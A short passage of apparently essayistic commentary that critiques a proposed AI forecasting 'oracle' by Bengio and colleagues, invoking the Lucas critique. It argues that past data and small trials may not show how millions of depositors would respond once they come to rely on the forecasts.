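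The design also relies on an assumption like the one Lucas criticised. Bengio and colleagues require that the causal mechanisms behind future events already operate in the past data. This is reasonable for physics, but for depositors it holds only if the mechanism includes how people learn to trust an oracle, and the data may contain few examples of that. They suggest letting forecasts affect outcomes on a small scale and adding the results to the training data. Such trials could measure how a few hundred people respond to a new forecaster, but millions of readers who have relied on it for years may respond differently.
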